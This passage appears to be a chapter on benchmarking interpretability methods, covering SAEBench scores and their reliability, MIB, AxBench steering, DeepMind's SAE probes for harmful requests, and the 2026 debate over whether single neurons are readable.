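Planted circuits and hidden behaviours give researchers a known answer to check against, but most people who build interpretability tools want to know how well the tools work on ordinary models. For this they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks and scores for comparing methods. A benchmark has to rank methods in the same order when it is rerun with different random choices. Repeatable scores are useful only if they also measure something that matters, such as whether latents match the model's features or help with a practical task.

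### Eight scores for sparse autoencoders

Researchers who proposed a new SAE design usually showed that it reconstructed activations better than older designs with the same number of active latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used eight scores to test whether such gains carry over to things people want from an SAE.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when it has to use the SAE's reconstruction |
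| Automated interpretability | How well a language model can tell from a latent's label which passages activate it |
| Sparse probing | How well one latent, or a few, can detect a chosen concept, such as French text |
| RAVEL | Whether swapping latents changes one fact about a city or person but not others |
| Feature absorption | How often a latent for a broad property stays silent because a narrower latent has taken over |
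| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents makes the model fail questions on dangerous biology but not on other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents removes an unwanted cue from a classifier |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the latents for one class harms the detection of that class only |

Feature absorption happens because SAEs are trained to keep few latents active. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a "pig" latent and a "mammal" latent must activate both for a text about pigs. It can activate just one if it instead learns "pig" and "mammal, except pigs". In practice, a latent for "starts with S" might fire on 95 per cent of words that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5 per cent. A label written from the latent's top examples would not reveal these exceptions.

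For SCR, researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier learns to use gender as well as profession. Suppose it is right 60 per cent of the time on a balanced set of biographies, while a classifier trained on balanced data is right 90 per cent of the time. If deleting the latents most associated with gender raises the first classifier's accuracy to 70 per cent, that closes a third of the gap, so the SCR score is 0.33.

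Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, mostly on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. SAEs with better reconstruction didn't reliably score better on other measures. The clearest example was the Matryoshka design, which trains the first part of the dictionary to work as a smaller dictionary by itself. On Gemma, it reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best designs but came first on five of the eight scores when 40 to 200 latents were active at a time.

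Dictionary size had mixed effects too. Increasing it from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and label scores for all designs, but most designs scored worse on absorption and SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suspect feature splitting is the cause, since a concept spread over many narrow latents is harder to remove by deleting a few. They report the eight scores separately because any weights for combining them would be arbitrary. They also note that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks, so the SAE with the best score may still be a poor choice.

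### What a small loss in reconstruction costs

Reconstruction scores are also easy to misread. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. To score an SAE, researchers make the model use the SAE's reconstruction at one layer and see how much the loss rises. The usual summary is

loss recovered = (H₀ − H_SAE) / (H₀ − H)

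where H is the model's ordinary loss, H_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is the loss when researchers set the activations at that layer to zero.

Zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that H₀ is very large and nearly any SAE scores well. Suppose H is 2.00, H_SAE is 2.25 and H₀ is 11, about the loss from guessing evenly among 60,000 tokens. The SAE then recovers 8.75/9, or 97 per cent, of the loss. But loss falls slowly as training compute increases. If lowering this kind of model's loss from 2.25 to 2.00 takes ten times as much compute, the model with the SAE inserted predicts text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

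Similarly, *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025), citing work by Gao and co-workers, reports that inserting a single SAE's reconstructions into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. To study circuits that run through several layers, researchers need an SAE at each layer, and the errors can add up.

Measuring the damage in compute is difficult because it requires a good estimate of how loss falls with compute for that kind of model. It also doesn't show which features are missing, since an SAE could represent one topic perfectly and drop another without this being visible in the average loss. Perfect reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found anything, either. Karvonen and colleagues included principal component analysis, which expresses the activations in a rotated set of coordinates. It reconstructs them exactly, but nearly every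 component is active on every token, so the components are no easier to interpret than the original activations.

### Testing the benchmark itself

In 2026, Chanin, who had helped develop SAEBench, examined six scores from the suite. One was a newer version of sparse probing called sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of five.

He first ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, changing only the evaluation's random seed, so any difference between runs was noise. He calculated that the scores of two SAEs, each evaluated once, must differ by about 3.93 times the standard deviation of those five runs for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. For sae-probes with five latents, the standard deviation was 0.002, so a difference of 0.008 was enough. For TPP with 50 deleted latents, it was 0.021, so the difference had to be 0.083, although the average score was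 only 0.094.

He then scored four SAEs repeatedly during training. Most scores rose, as they should if training improves an SAE. But SCR and TPP both fell when the tests deleted 500 latents. When the tests deleted ten latents, the usual setting, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs.

A falling score may be accurate, because an SAE might get better at reconstruction while getting worse at keeping concepts apart, as larger dictionaries seem to do. The scores are harder to defend this way on the artificial activations from SynthSAEBench, where Chanin knew the true features. He compared each score with how closely the directions of 35 trained SAEs matched those features. For SCR, the rank correlation was 0.65 with ten deleted latents but −0.64 with 500. Even with ten, an SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP's correlation was about zero at its usual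 setting. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

Sparse probing did better, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.87 when the probe could use 16 latents and the task involved features that the SAE had room to learn. But it barely distinguished between SAEs when the task was to detect a single feature. Nearly all of them scored above 0.99, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin couldn't check automated interpretability or RAVEL this way, because artificial activations contain no text to label or facts to edit.

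Another of his tests complicates the recommendation. He shuffled the decoder of a working SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent fired at the same times as before but had another latent's direction. He also made an SAE with random weights and the same number of active latents.

| Score | Working SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
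| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, ten latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Sae-probes, which Chanin considers the most reliable of the six, did not detect that every direction was wrong. Like automated interpretability, it depends only on when latents fire. SCR and TPP, the two scores he would drop, detected the fault. Without them, RAVEL would be the only remaining score that tests the directions, which need to be right for anyone who plans to steer or ablate a model with an SAE. However, a shuffled decoder is an extreme fault, and a score that detects it may still be useless for choosing between two decent SAEs.

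Researchers mostly want a benchmark to help them choose between decent SAEs. Sae-probes could separate BatchTopK from Matryoshka SAEs throughout training. Chanin then trained four slightly different Matryoshka variants, three times each, and worked out how much of the variation in each score came from the choice of variant. For sae-probes with one latent, the choice of variant accounted for 27 per cent of the variation, differences between training runs for 8 per cent, and changes from one checkpoint to the next for the other 65 per cent. Only seven of 34 scores had more than 20 per cent of their variation come from the choice of variant, the level he treated as reliable evidence of a difference. Four of those seven measured reconstruction or similar basic properties.

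On nine of the 34 scores, each of the three training runs produced a different winner. Random winners would do this 38 per cent of the time, so the result doesn't by itself prove that these scores are useless, but it shows how little one run can establish. The scores also agreed much less with each other when the SAEs were similar, with an average correlation between their rankings of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the very different SAEs. Most proposed improvements to SAEs are small, and SAEBench can't be used to reliably determine whether a small change is an improvement.

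### Circuits and variables

SAEBench covers only SAEs. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares a wider range of methods on four tasks and five models. It has two tracks.

The first is for methods that find circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes how entrants submit either circuits of several sizes or an importance score for every component, from which the organisers can build the circuits. The organisers measure faithfulness at each size and take the area under the resulting curve. If one method's circuit recovers 80 per cent of the model's performance with a twentieth of the connections, and another's needs half of them to do as well, the first method gets the larger area. Measuring several sizes avoids having to choose a single one, at which either method might happen to look good. The results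 are also comparable because every entry is tested with the same procedure, but that doesn't show that the procedure ablates the rest of the network in the right way.

The second track is for methods that locate a variable, such as the city in the Eiffel Tower example. Entrants say where in the model the variable is and supply a map that turns the activation there into new coordinates. The map might be an SAE or a rotation found by distributed alignment search. The organisers change the part of the activation that the entrant says holds the variable and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

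Mueller and colleagues found that distributed alignment search did best on this track, and that SAE latents did no better than the activation's original coordinates. The success of distributed alignment search is unsurprising, because it trains on swaps much like those in the test, while SAEs are trained without information about the task. The comparison with the original coordinates counts more against SAEs, because those coordinates require no training. On the circuit track, the best methods were those that estimate each connection's effect and those that train a mask.

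BlackboxNLP, a research workshop on analysing language models, held a competition on MIB later in 2025. Combining several circuit-finding methods improved results, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. On the variable track, non-linear maps improved scores substantially. But Sutter and colleagues got perfect matches even on random networks, so a higher score may mean only that the map itself did more of the computation.

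### Steering compared with simpler methods

A different approach is to ignore the features and compare how well an explanation and other methods do the same job. *AxBench* (2025) does this for steering. Researchers choose a concept, steer the model towards it while the model follows an ordinary instruction, and have another language model rate the answer. The answer gets a score of 0, 1 or 2 for each of three criteria, which are including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. If the steering is so strong that the model only repeats the word "cake", the answer therefore scores zero overall, even if it gets full marks for the concept.

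SAEs did worse than simple methods, including asking for the concept in the prompt and steering with the difference between the model's average activations on texts with and without the concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer what they call a partial rebuttal. When they selected and labelled latents using a procedure trained on examples, SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, on the same benchmark. So the poor result was at least partly due to the choice of latents, and the dictionaries contained better ones. But the procedure required labelled examples of each concept, and a researcher who has those can compute a difference of averages without training an SAE.

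Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are better for steering. They used 90 SAEs of five designs, trained on three language models, with between about 50 and 820 latents active at a time. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's label score and steering with AxBench's steering score, using 100 latents from each SAE. Kendall's rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30, which means that of two SAEs picked at random, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

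The link was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with a correlation of 0.54 when about 50 latents were active. With 520 or more, the correlation was slightly negative but indistinguishable from zero. Jørgensen and Hansen dispute the importance of sparsity. They report successful steering with less sparse SAEs, even when they chose latents only for their interpretability.

Wang and colleagues then chose latents by their effects, amplifying one at a time and measuring how much this sharpened or flattened the model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens. Steering with the latents that had the largest effect scored 52.5 per cent higher than with those picked by the best earlier rule. Among these latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering performance disappeared.

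This fits the slight negative correlation that Paulo and colleagues found between scores for firing and scores for effects. A label score measures whether someone can tell when a latent fires, while steering forces the latent on where it may never fire on its own. Wang and colleagues' main comparison is between whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether better-labelled latents within a single SAE steer better.

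### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in SAEs, ran the most influential test of usefulness. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a major advance, they should already let researchers do something that was previously difficult. They tested SAEs on detecting when a user is asking a chat model for help with something harmful.

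An ordinary linear probe can use any combination of activations, including ones that match the labels only by accident. If "harmful" examples in the training data tend to be longer, for instance, the probe may learn to detect length. A probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less prone to this, and so should work better on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 prompts, using Gemma 2 9B. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's refusals. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmless prompts look harmful.

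The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 latents, a probe did well on new prompts of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. The harmful and harmless training prompts came from two collections with different formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket, and the latents that best separated the two groups revealed the difference. The team corrected the formatting before the main comparison, and this may have helped the linear probes too.

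The project also showed that average label scores can hide uninterpretable latents that fire often. Suppose a dictionary has 16,000 latents, and 160 of them make no sense but each fire on a tenth of all tokens. They make up 1 per cent of the dictionary, so they barely affect the average. But about 16 of them are active on a typical token, and if 80 latents are active in total, a fifth of the active latents are uninterpretable. Smith and colleagues therefore tried weighting each latent's score by how often it fires.

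Other work reached a similar conclusion. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary ones when training examples were scarce or mislabelled, or when the test data differed from the training data. According to Chanin's summary, the SAE probes did worse in all three conditions. The researchers also found that simple methods were about as good as SAEs at finding spurious correlations and bad data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say they were misled several times by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong enough method to compare with.

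Smith and colleagues announced that they were giving basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They were worried that so much work had produced so few practical successes. They didn't consider SAEs useless, and said their own result alone wouldn't have been enough to change course.

### Pragmatic interpretability and its critics

In December 2025, the team extended this reasoning to the whole field. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test today and which stand in for a problem they expect later. Researchers are supposed to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only when those fail. They can still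 do curiosity-driven research, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check whether it has found anything. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post appeared, Nanda presents the change as a way to have more impact on the safety of current models.

Critics object that testing explanations by their usefulness favors the wrong methods. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods require the extra work of looking inside a model, yet have to beat simpler methods that don't. Researchers then continue with the methods that win this comparison, even if others would explain more about the model. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that the uses of basic understanding are hard to foresee. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be useful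 for, least of all within ten years.

These objections are about research strategy. There is also a logical problem, because an explanation can be true and still fail a test of usefulness. Suppose Gemma has no single feature for harmful intent, but represents weapons, secrecy, requests for instructions and dozens of other things that together usually indicate harm. A perfect SAE would give each of these its own latent. A probe limited to one latent would then fail even though every latent was correct, while a linear probe that weighed them all would succeed. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

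However, it can't explain all of their results. They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction, which combines all the active latents. A perfect SAE would reproduce the original activations exactly, so these probes would do as well as probes trained on the original activations. Instead, they did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts. This is good evidence that the SAE had lost information about harmful intent, whereas single latents could have failed even if the SAE were perfect.

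A wrongly labelled unit can still be useful, as with the tense direction in OLMo2-7B. Before Smith and colleagues corrected their prompt formatting, a latent for closing brackets could have helped separate their harmful prompts from their harmless ones. Someone who labelled it "harmful intent" would have been wrong about what it responded to, but could still have used it as a detector on those two collections. Prompts from other sources would probably have exposed the error. Success at a task is therefore better evidence for an explanation when the test includes cases where the explanation and its most likely rivals predict different results.

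Comparisons with linear probes also don't test one of the main reasons for wanting an SAE, which is to find things nobody thought to look for. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating strange behaviour with no known cause. AuditBench comes closer to testing that use, but SAEs helped little there overall.

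## The 2026 dispute over whether single neurons are readable

SAEs became popular largely because researchers believed that a model's own neurons were too polysemantic to study directly. Several groups challenged that belief in 2026. If they are right, researchers could avoid some of the problems with SAE dictionaries. Studying neurons doesn't require training a second network, so there is no reconstruction error and no set of learned features that differs between training runs of that network. But the groups tested different versions of the claim that neurons are readable.

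### Circuits made of neurons

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from neurons can be as small and as faithful as those built from SAE latents. Their main test was subject-verb agreement. For example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

Neurons had done badly in earlier comparisons, which often used the MLP's output vector instead of the neurons' own activations. That vector adds the neurons' contributions together, and its entries, like those of the residual stream, aren't natural units in the way that neurons are. Arora and colleagues made two changes. One was to switch to the neurons' own activations, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

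They also changed how they estimated each neuron's importance. The usual method averages gradients at several points between two prompts, which is slow and noisy in deep models. Their method, RelP, freezes the nonlinear steps at their values on the current prompt. This makes the model linear for that prompt, so one gradient is enough. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the plural sentence and 2 on the singular one, and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the lead of "have". The neuron's score is (5 − 2) × 0.2 = 0.6.

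Arora and colleagues kept the highest-scoring neurons and set the others to their average activations. Keeping about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons preserved nearly all of its preference for the right verb, and ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of it. On the list of five claims, this supports "whole account", but only for one narrow behaviour and only for the MLPs' share of it, since the experiment left the attention heads intact. The result doesn't establish what any of the 200 neurons means.

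A second experiment comes closer to that. Arora and colleagues asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found 257 neurons with high scores. They picked out 23 whose labels, written earlier by a language model, were especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Anthropic researchers had used transcoders to find the same groups in a different model. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer as expected from their labels. When the "Texas" group was suppressed, for instance, the model named the capital of another state. On most of 50 such questions, steering a single "say a capital" neuron could change the answer from the capital to the state.

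This is evidence for particular roles, because different groups had different effects, which the labels predicted. The evidence is weaker because the researchers chose the steering strength for each group from a wide range, and because only 23 of the 257 neurons (9 per cent) were labelled.

### Cats, cars and V shapes

The dispute reached a wider audience in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He helped establish the view he now rejects. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced what became the standard example of superposition in an image network.

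The most famous polysemantic neuron is the one in Inception v1 that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info gives the older interpretation in *what are polysemantic neurons*, which is that the two have no feature in common, as far as anyone can tell, and the neuron happened to acquire both. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. The Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) describes how his team reached this conclusion in *推翻一切！* (2026). Earlier researchers had generated images to activate the neuron as strongly as possible, but the training data contained so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these images whatever the neuron detected. Cammarata's team kept the generated images closer to real ones and also looked at what lowered the neuron's value. Foxes' faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water raised it, while balls, wheels and round faces lowered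 it.

Flames and water jets are useful test cases because the label "V shape" gives reason to expect the neuron to respond to them, while "cats and cars" does not. But these responses mainly show that "cats and cars" was too narrow. To show that "V shape" is right, researchers would also need to know how often V shapes fail to activate the neuron, and whether the label covers cats' legs, which AISafety.info lists among the neuron's triggers.

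The example from *Zoom In* was a circuit in which a car neuron fed into several dog neurons. The paper proposed that the network was storing "car" among the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads out that combination. According to Leiphone, Cammarata's team found that the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look alike on both sides, as many cars and dogs do in photographs. Cammarata adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw and that he knows of no other published example.

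His alternative to superposition is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern, then branches out during training to related patterns, and from those to others. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think these inputs were unrelated.

This idea is risky because a person can connect almost any two things in enough steps. Leiphone, for example, gives a chain from yellow rapeseed flowers to dogs in flower fields to broccoli. The order in which a neuron acquires its inputs is therefore better evidence than the chain. If "do it yourself" had come before "diy", the explanation would be wrong. Cammarata says the pattern has held in every network he has watched during training. A good control would be to ask the same people or AI agents to find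 chains linking randomly chosen inputs.

His team also tried to force superposition to appear by cutting one layer of Inception v1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. The ten neurons came to represent broader categories rather than arbitrary mixtures. One detected curves at angles that ten separate neurons had covered before. This counts against the idea that a network short of neurons always uses the same ones to represent unrelated features. However, Elhage and colleagues' small networks made features share neurons only when the features were rare, and curves may be too common in photographs for that.

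A model could also have both readable neurons and superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that language models compress features in the residual stream but not in their neurons, because the stream needs compression more and compressing in both places would create too much interference. She also notes that one method of splitting a model's weights into components finds fewer active components than there are neurons. If she is right, SAEs might still be useful for the residual stream.

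### What the 90 per cent figure counts

Cammarata's most quoted figure concerns the poles of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers. One of them, the gate, first passes through a smooth relative of ReLU, which keeps it near zero unless its weighted sum is positive. The other can be positive or negative. If the gate's sum is 3, the function returns about 2.86. Multiplying that by 2 gives an activation of about 5.7, and multiplying it by −2 gives about −5.7. The neuron then adds its output vector, scaled by the activation, to the residual stream, so a negative activation reverses the vector's direction. The positive and negative sides are the neuron's two poles, and each can have its own role.

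From preliminary audits, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. The figure would be lower for whole neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81 per cent of neurons would have one main job at each pole.

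The figure also depends on how weak an activation must be before researchers ignore it. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. With a high threshold, only the Titanic counts. Lowering the threshold adds the related subjects. The result also depends on whether the threshold is a fraction of the neuron's maximum activation or a percentage of passages. Suppose a neuron exceeds half its maximum activation in 1 of every 100,000 passages. In a sample of 100,000, the top 0.1 per cent is 100 passages, and 99 of them activate the neuron at less than half its maximum.

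The number of jobs a neuron appears to have also depends on how researchers divide them. Similar idioms in two languages could count as one job or two. An automated tool listed several unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron because it analysed only the preceding text, which did not show that the neuron often predicts the word "boat". Cammarata says he included an overall figure because early readers wanted one, and he warns against treating it as precise. In smaller samples he examined more closely, about 97 per cent of strong activations were not arbitrary mixtures.

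For comparison, he recalls that OpenAI's 2023 project found about 1.7 per cent of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and definitions have all changed since then, so the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent doesn't measure how much clearer neurons have become.

An audit of this kind supports only the lowest of the five claims, "readable", which means that an observer learns something about the text when a pole fires. The remaining 2 to 4 per cent of poles could still matter to a safety auditor, because in a model with a million neurons they would number 40,000 to 80,000.

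### Removing and simulating neurons in a newer model

Goodfire followed the essay in November with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which reports measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the chosen experts' activations to zero on every token, the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent, which would take a loss of 2.00 to about 2.06. In the earlier example, where lowering the loss from 2.25 to 2.00 took ten times as much compute, this rise would be equivalent to training the model with about six-tenths of the compute.

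The result isn't trivial, even though dropping the smallest numbers in any list does the least damage. If the activations had followed a bell curve centred on zero, the strongest 7.8 per cent would have held only about 38 per cent of their total squared size, and dropping the rest would probably have hurt performance much more. The experiment supports calling strong activations "used" as a group, but it doesn't show that they have meanings. The surviving neurons also differ from token to token, so 92 per cent of the model's neurons couldn't be permanently deleted.

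To find out what neurons do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each one and which later neurons use its output, then grouped similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare "tornado" mode. Both words end in "ado", so this neuron could again be counted as having one job or two. Modes describe a neuron's role more directly than its top examples do, because they include how later neurons use its output.

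AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways. Given a description, a judge could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text makes this test easy, and if a neuron seldom fires, most of the passages that such a judge flags in ordinary use could still be ones that don't activate it.

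A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron token by token where it fires strongly, and measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron the simulated activations repaired. Tigges and colleagues report a score of 73 per cent. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.012 and at most 0.010 of that was repairable, a simulation that repaired 0.0073 would get this score. Unlike with a correlation, predicting activations that the model hardly uses adds little to the score. But a description only has to predict when the neuron fires and how strongly, because the real neuron's output weights determine what effect the activations have. It could score well and be wrong about what the output is for.

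The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. This is a demanding test of whether a description captures something that activates the neuron, but it doesn't test whether the description captures everything that does.

Tigges and colleagues included random directions as a baseline in their study of modes. This baseline is especially important for neurons because, in Bolukbasi and colleagues' work on BERT, annotators found patterns in the top sentences for random directions about as often as in those for neurons. The claim that neurons are the right units therefore holds only if they are easier to explain than arbitrary combinations of neurons.

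### Judging a neuron by its output

A neuron that fires on unrelated texts might still have the same effect each time. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied this possibility in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, as part of Anthropic's Fellows programme. They used the Jacobian lens, a tool for translating internal vectors into words, to examine what each neuron adds to the residual stream.

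One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Both times it makes the model more likely to output "John", although its inputs make it look polysemantic. An automatically written description of when it fires didn't include that name.

A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so context can change only the strength and sign of its direct contribution. The neuron can still be hard to read if that vector stands for several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

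These findings are more direct evidence of a neuron's role than descriptions of when it fires. They can miss some distinctions, though, because a tool that translates vectors into words will tend to count two different people named John as one concept. Later layers might also use different parts of the same vector in different contexts.

With facts, however, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got one wrong, so single neurons rarely store a fact by themselves. A "whole account" of even one fact would therefore list many neurons. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, which suggests that an investigator could still follow how the model recalls it.

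### More neurons per token in larger models

The figure of 92.2 per cent comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about twenty times as many. The same happened in every family of dense models, which have no separate experts.

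| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are much larger than Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons because the 286,000 have to preserve the model's predictions in general, while the 200 had to preserve only one choice, between a singular and a plural verb. One behaviour can therefore have a short explanation even when a complete account of the model would be far too long to read, and the complete account gets longer as models grow.

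inneratom-ai also point out that Tigges and colleagues left one always-active expert in each layer untouched. They had kept 320 of 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 per cent. If the extra expert had 512 neurons, for example, the model would really have kept 832 of 4,608, or 18 per cent, which matches inneratom-ai's figure. When they ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent.

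They also tested why experts' neurons look so selective. In two other mixture-of-experts models, they replaced the router with a simple algorithm that groups similar tokens, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent clarity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens beforehand. This may not be true of Goodfire's model, because its router depends much less on which token it is given.

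This is compatible with the claim that most neurons have one main function, since a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token and each could have a clear label. But it makes the claim less useful to anyone who hopes to check a large model by reading its neurons.

### What the critics dispute

The best-known objections appeared in *MIT Technology Review*, whose reporting *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Christopher Potts, who has also criticised SAEs, said Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said people understand less than 0.01 per cent of top models' inner workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook for interpretability.

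Potts's first complaint fits the essay better than the later work. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, but experiments by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap have since tested parts of it. Potts's second complaint is stronger, because using neurons avoids reconstruction error but doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Different sets of neurons in one model can sometimes account for the same behaviour.

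Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent are compatible because they measure different things. Labelling each neuron does not explain how neurons work together through their connections. When Arora and colleagues traced connections between neurons for subject-verb agreement, they needed about 100,000 connections, far more than the number of neurons, to preserve just over 80 per cent of the behaviour.

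Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far and that he wasn't offering a full solution. He accepts that the importance of combinations of neurons is still an open question. That is a substantial concession, because SAEs are meant to find meaningful combinations.

Evidence on usefulness gives Nanda's view some support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons from their labels and outputs, without training anything. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they were about as good as trained methods, and they also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Since neurons need no extra training, they are a reasonable alternative to try before training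 an SAE, but they haven't clearly outperformed the simpler methods that SAEs also struggled to beat.

The last of the five claims, that explanations hold on new inputs, has the least support. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests harder ones: jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, tokens known to make models behave strangely, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. Explanations are most likely to fail on inputs like these, where a neuron with one clear function in ordinary text might do something else.

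The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This commercial interest makes tests by outsiders more valuable. inneratom-ai are planning one, a labelling study of the 90 per cent claim. Its result will depend on where they set the threshold for weak activations and what they count as one job, so they should fix both before they look at any neurons.

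## Explaining the internal states of frontier models in words

Even when every neuron or latent has a clear label, someone still has to work out what the active ones mean together. Several groups now do this with a verbalizer, a language model that describes activations in sentences people can read directly. But a verbalizer can write a fluent, plausible paragraph about an activation even when it has extracted very little information from it.

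### Natural language autoencoders

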